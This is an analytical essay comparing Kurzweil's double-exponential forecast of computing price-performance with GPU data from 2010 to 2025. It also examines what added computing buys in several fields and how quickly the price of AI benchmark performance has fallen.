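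Both arguments are sound, because they answer different questions. A chart of the cost of running neural networks should count 4-bit operations, as long as the results are equally good. The fixed-precision series are better for testing the claim that the price of calculation has fallen at an ever-increasing rate. They show GPU price-performance doubling about every two and a half years. The operations-times-bits series is a reasonable compromise, but it covers only three years.

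Gains from lowering precision also can't continue for long. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the number of bits will keep falling, so they object to Huang's law as a forecast. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings. Only two more are possible before each number is a single bit, and by the usual rule they would make operations at most four times cheaper.

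## Did the double-exponential forecast come true?

Kurzweil's 2001 formula was close for 2010 but far too high for 2023, when good-value graphics cards did about a hundredth of the calculations per dollar that it predicted. Price-performance kept growing exponentially between those years, but the growth did not speed up as the formula requires.

### The formula against real machines

Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10¹² calculations per second per $1,000 for 2010, 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023 and 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025. The *LessWrong* post *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* lists speeds and prices for two consumer graphics cards on sale in 2023. One of them, AMD's RX 7600, did 21.5 trillion 32-bit calculations per second and cost $270, so $1,000 would have bought about 80 trillion (8 × 10¹³) per second.

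The figures for the other two dates are partly estimated. The 2010 figure extrapolates back from the RX 7600 at the rates of improvement that Epoch AI and Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs. The 2025 figure for a consumer card assumes that 32-bit price-performance kept doubling every two and a half years. The table also includes Nvidia's B300, priced at $26,000. That is the 2025 price of the older H100, so the table probably overstates the B300's price-performance.

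| Year | Formula | Hardware | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.1 × 10¹² | Consumer card, 32-bit (estimate) | 2–4 × 10¹² | 2–4 times too low |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | RX 7600, 32-bit | 8 × 10¹³ | 140 times too high |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | RTX 4090, 32-bit | 5 × 10¹³ | 210 times too high |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | RTX 4090, 8-bit | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 26 times too high |
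| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | Consumer card, 32-bit (estimate) | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 360 times too high |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | B300 at $26,000, 32-bit | 4 × 10¹³ | 1,200 times too high |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | B300 at $26,000, 4-bit | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 90 times too high |

For 2025, the formula's prediction is about two and a half to three orders of magnitude too high for 32-bit operations and about two orders too high for 4-bit ones. To match it, a B300 would have to sell for about $22 based on its 32-bit performance, or about $280 based on its 4-bit performance.

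The 8-bit figure for the RTX 4090 comes from a comment under the post. The post's table lists the card's 8-bit speed as 82.58 trillion operations a second, but the commenter explains that this is the speed of its general-purpose circuits on 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. Its matrix-multiplication circuits reach 661 trillion at 8 bits.

Kurzweil's chart uses constant dollars, so the 2023 cards' prices need to be adjusted for inflation. US prices rose by about three-quarters between 2000 and 2023, which makes the cards' scores almost twice as high in 2000 dollars. But a graphics card also needs a computer to run in, and adding the price of a $500 machine to that of the RX 7600 cuts its score by about two-thirds.

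The post describes the RX 7600 as essentially on trend. On Kurzweil's chart, the card would sit about one gridline below the formula's curve. Each gridline represents a hundredfold increase, but a gap of that size is easy to overlook on a chart covering more than a century.

### When did the curves part?

The good result for 2010 is due in large part to the switch to graphics chips. General processors fell behind the formula in the mid-2000s. If they had started at the formula's value for 2000 and improved at the average rates in Coyle and Hampton's tests, their price-performance would have been about half the formula's value by 2005 and a sixteenth of it by 2010.

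If we work back from the RX 7600 again, a good GPU in 2006 gave roughly ten times as much computing per dollar as the formula predicts for that year. But GPU price-performance was doubling only every two to three years, while the formula's doubling time was approaching one year. The formula's predictions overtook actual GPU price-performance between about 2011 and 2013. They were ten times too high by 2017 or 2018 and more than a hundred times too high by 2023.

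Growth between 2010 and 2023 is a fairer test of acceleration than the level in any one year. The formula implies a 9,500-fold gain over that period, while the measured GPU rates imply a gain of 20 to 40 times. Adjusting for inflation multiplies the measured gain by about 1.4. Even comparing 32-bit work in 2010 with 8-bit work in 2023, which counts the drop in precision as progress, gives a gain of only 100 to 200 times.

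### Would a straight line have done better?

A plain exponential that uses the average growth rate since 1945 predicts 2023 and 2025 much better than the formula does. The forecasts in the next table all start from Kurzweil's value for 2000, 2.5 billion calculations per second per $1,000, and differ only in their growth after that.

| Growth after 2000 | Doubling time | 2010 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
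| Kurzweil's formula | 1.2 years, shrinking | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pace of the 1980s and 1990s | 1.2 years | 8 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Nordhaus's average for 1945–2000 | 1.5 years | 2 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Line through the formula's values for 1945 and 2000 | 1.7 years | 2 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's floating-point rate | 2.3 years | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹² |
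| Consumer graphics cards, 32-bit | | 2–4 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |

The second row is based on AI Impacts' reading of Nordhaus's data, which gives a tenfold gain every four years. The fifth row comes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for emulating brains. AI Impacts reports that they found floating-point operations per dollar growing tenfold every 7.7 years, and instructions per dollar growing tenfold every 5.6 years.

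Nordhaus's average comes within a factor of two of the graphics cards in both 2023 and 2025. Some of that is luck, since the average was about ten times too low in 2010, when the formula was nearly right. The average also depends on how Nordhaus measures computing. With the floating-point rate, it would have been more than thirty times too low by 2023.

The table also shows that the formula failed for two reasons. A forecast that kept the doubling time of the 1980s and 1990s would still have been about 18 times too high for 2023. The formula's further acceleration multiplies that error by almost eight. Kurzweil's larger mistake was therefore to assume that the unusually fast growth of the late twentieth century would last, and any forecaster who drew a straight line through those two decades would have made the same mistake.

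### The milestone for 2023

Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in 2023. The 2001 essay put this at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* put it at 10¹⁶. The 2001 essay also says that personal computers would reach this level by around 2020, although its own formula gives only about an eighteenth of a brain for $1,000 in that year. The RX 7600 gave less than one-hundredth of the lower figure per $1,000. If 32-bit price-performance continues to double every two and a half years, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2040.

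But the forecast is for neural-network calculations, which Kurzweil expected to be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. Dividing the forecast by a hundred gives 1.1 × 10¹⁴ conventional calculations for 2023, which the RX 7600 almost reaches.

The hundredfold saving did not happen. On the RTX 4090, 8-bit operations run eight times as fast as 32-bit ones, or sixteen times as fast with sparsity, which skips zeros. At that highest speed, $1,000 bought about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a twelfth of the 2005 estimate for the brain and a twenty-fourth of the 2001 estimate. The real shortfall may be twice as large, because chipmakers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and a simulated connection normally needs both. Kurzweil thought the saving would be easiest to achieve with partly analog electronics, which these cards don't use.

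Dividing by a hundred also makes the otherwise successful forecast for 2010 far too low. It becomes 11 billion conventional calculations per second, and a good graphics card did roughly 200 to 350 times as many. The adjustment lowers the whole curve without making it less steep, so it can improve the forecast for one date only by worsening it for another.

Lowering the estimate of the brain's computing power has a similar problem, because the 2001 formula then predicts an earlier date. A commenter under the *LessWrong* post argues that each connection does fewer than ten useful calculations a second, not 200, which would bring the brain down to about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The formula reaches that in 2020. Kurzweil's own revised figure in 2024 was 10¹⁴, which the formula reaches in 2016, and $1,000 of hardware could do roughly that by 2023, about seven years late.

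### Kurzweil's defense

The best evidence for Kurzweil is his later data. In 2024, he put the latest machine at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. In his data, price-performance doubled 54 times between 1939 and 2023, compared with 58 times under the 2001 formula. Few technological forecasts would fit 84 years of data that well, but 61 of those years had already passed when he made this one.

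Most of the difference comes after 2000. Under the formula, price-performance doubles 22 times between 2000 and 2023. Rising from the formula's value for 2000 to Kurzweil's latest figure would take fewer than 16 doublings. His restated doubling time is also a constant 16 months, whereas the formula's falls to 11 months by 2023. The later data therefore support long-run exponential growth but contradict the predicted acceleration.

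Jurvetson still defends the double-exponential claim. *Moore's Law over 125 years* describes a double exponential that has held for more than 120 years, with computing power per dollar doubling every year for the last 35. But doubling every year for 35 years produces a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Under Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time should have shrunk by about a third over that period.

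The *LessWrong* post argues more carefully that studies of recent hardware cover only one technology. If GPUs are reaching the flat part of their S-curve, a short record will show slow growth even while the century-long trend continues, and a new technology could return price-performance to that trend. The post also suggests that mass production and heavy investment could make chips cheaper without making them faster.

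This could happen, but the gap is already large. Kurzweil's formula gives 2.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second per $1,000 for 2030. Reaching that from the RX 7600 would take a 35,000-fold gain in seven years, or a doubling every five and a half months. Even the gain forecast in the post, very roughly a thousandfold by 2030, would leave price-performance at about 1/35 of the formula's value.

The post's strongest historical claim is that exponential forecasts made a decade ahead at any time in the past century would have been consistently wrong, by a growing margin. This is also doubtful. In Nordhaus's estimates, improvement slowed after 1975, so an exponential forecast based on the previous decade's rate would have been too optimistic. The same is true of a forecast made in 2000 from the pace of the 1990s.

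*Halfway to the Singularity* forecasts that $1,000 will likely buy 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2045, or perhaps 10¹⁹ at most. Kurzweil's formula gives 2 × 10²⁴ for that year. If 32-bit price-performance keeps doubling every two and a half years, $1,000 will buy about 4 × 10¹⁶, slightly above the essay's likely range.

### How much do more calculations buy?

A chart of calculations per dollar doesn't show what people gain from those calculations. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measured that gain in five fields by comparing the performance of programs and forecasting systems with the logarithm of the computing power they used.

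| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation that computing explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | Error falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Predicting the shape of proteins | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploration | Drilling success rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

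In each field, computing power had to grow exponentially to produce steady gains. If a chess program considers ten possible moves at each turn, it has to evaluate 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. In weather forecasting, doubling the detail of a model in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much computing.

The US weather agency increased its computing power almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. That improvement is valuable, but forecast accuracy improved far more slowly than computing price-performance does in Kurzweil's chart.

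These results make it more important whether the trend line is straight or curved. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, an agency with a fixed budget gets ten times as much computing every eight years or so, and with it another third of a degree. The 2001 formula implies almost four tenfold increases between 2010 and 2023, which would have gained about 1.3 degrees. The GPU rates imply less than half of that. These fields progress at a steady pace when computing improves exponentially. For hardware alone to accelerate their progress, computing would have to follow something like Kurzweil's double exponential.

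The estimates probably overstate hardware's contribution. Software improved over the same years, so a simple comparison of performance with computing power counts some of the gains from software as gains from hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at world-champion level on a single 1994 personal computer, years before IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with specialized hardware. They respond to this objection by noting that engineers in these fields run experiments showing that more computing improves results. Those experiments are good evidence that computing helps, but they don't establish how much.

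The evidence is also uneven. The protein result rests on five systems, including both versions of AlphaFold, so a change of method could explain much of it. The oil result covers only one company, because the data for three others were too sparse or unreliable, and it adjusts for drilling getting harder as the easy sites run out. A success rate can't keep rising by 43 points, so that relationship, at least, has to flatten.

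### The falling price of AI performance

In AI, the price of results has fallen much faster than the price of calculation. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling by a factor of 13 each year. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games, and looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates.

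In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctorate-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, a newer one could do it for about 0.04 cents a question, less than 1/700 of the earlier price.

Roodman and Bye describe the 13-fold annual fall in the price of AI as six times faster than the fall in the price of computing. They are comparing logarithmic rates. A 13-fold fall is 3.7 halvings a year, and one-sixth of that is about 0.6 halvings, which makes computing about 1.5 times cheaper each year, rather than 13 ÷ 6, or about 2.2, times cheaper. This is close to the 49 percent annual gain that Epoch found for AI chips. Their statement that the price of AI fell 54 times faster than that of electricity must be read the same way. Dividing 13 by 54 would imply that electricity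 became about four times more expensive each year, but it got cheaper.

If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, hardware accounts for about one-sixth of the fall in the price of AI answers, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from better software and from pricing. A model that needs a tenth of the calculations to answer a question cuts the price of the answer tenfold, but this doesn't show up on Kurzweil's chart because a dollar still buys the same number of calculations.

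Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They multiplied the price of each token, the unit of text that AI companies charge for, by the number of tokens each model used on a test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To remove the effect of competition on profit margins, they then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and run. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, a gain of about threefold a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms. This gain was larger than the contribution of either hardware or competition.

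They also found that the cost of running the best models of each date rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as the models became larger and did more reasoning. Buyers who always want the latest model may therefore never see their bills fall.

Other measures of AI prices fall much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index that adjusts for the capability of every model on sale, instead of following only the cheapest one to reach a given score. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, but it did not fall in the last six months of that period. The data did not establish any decline in the price of a completed task. That result doesn't refute the 13-fold figure, because Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data.

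Prices can also fall because companies accept losses. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, points out that investors have let AI companies charge less than their costs, and expects that the curve would look much flatter if it included those losses.

Even at face value, the 13-fold figure isn't evidence of a double exponential. Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), measures the trend only since 2023, and coarser evidence suggests that the rate was about the same back to late 2021. A constant rate would make the fall in price an ordinary exponential. For any particular score, the price falls more slowly over time, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that score to less than fivefold a year two years later.
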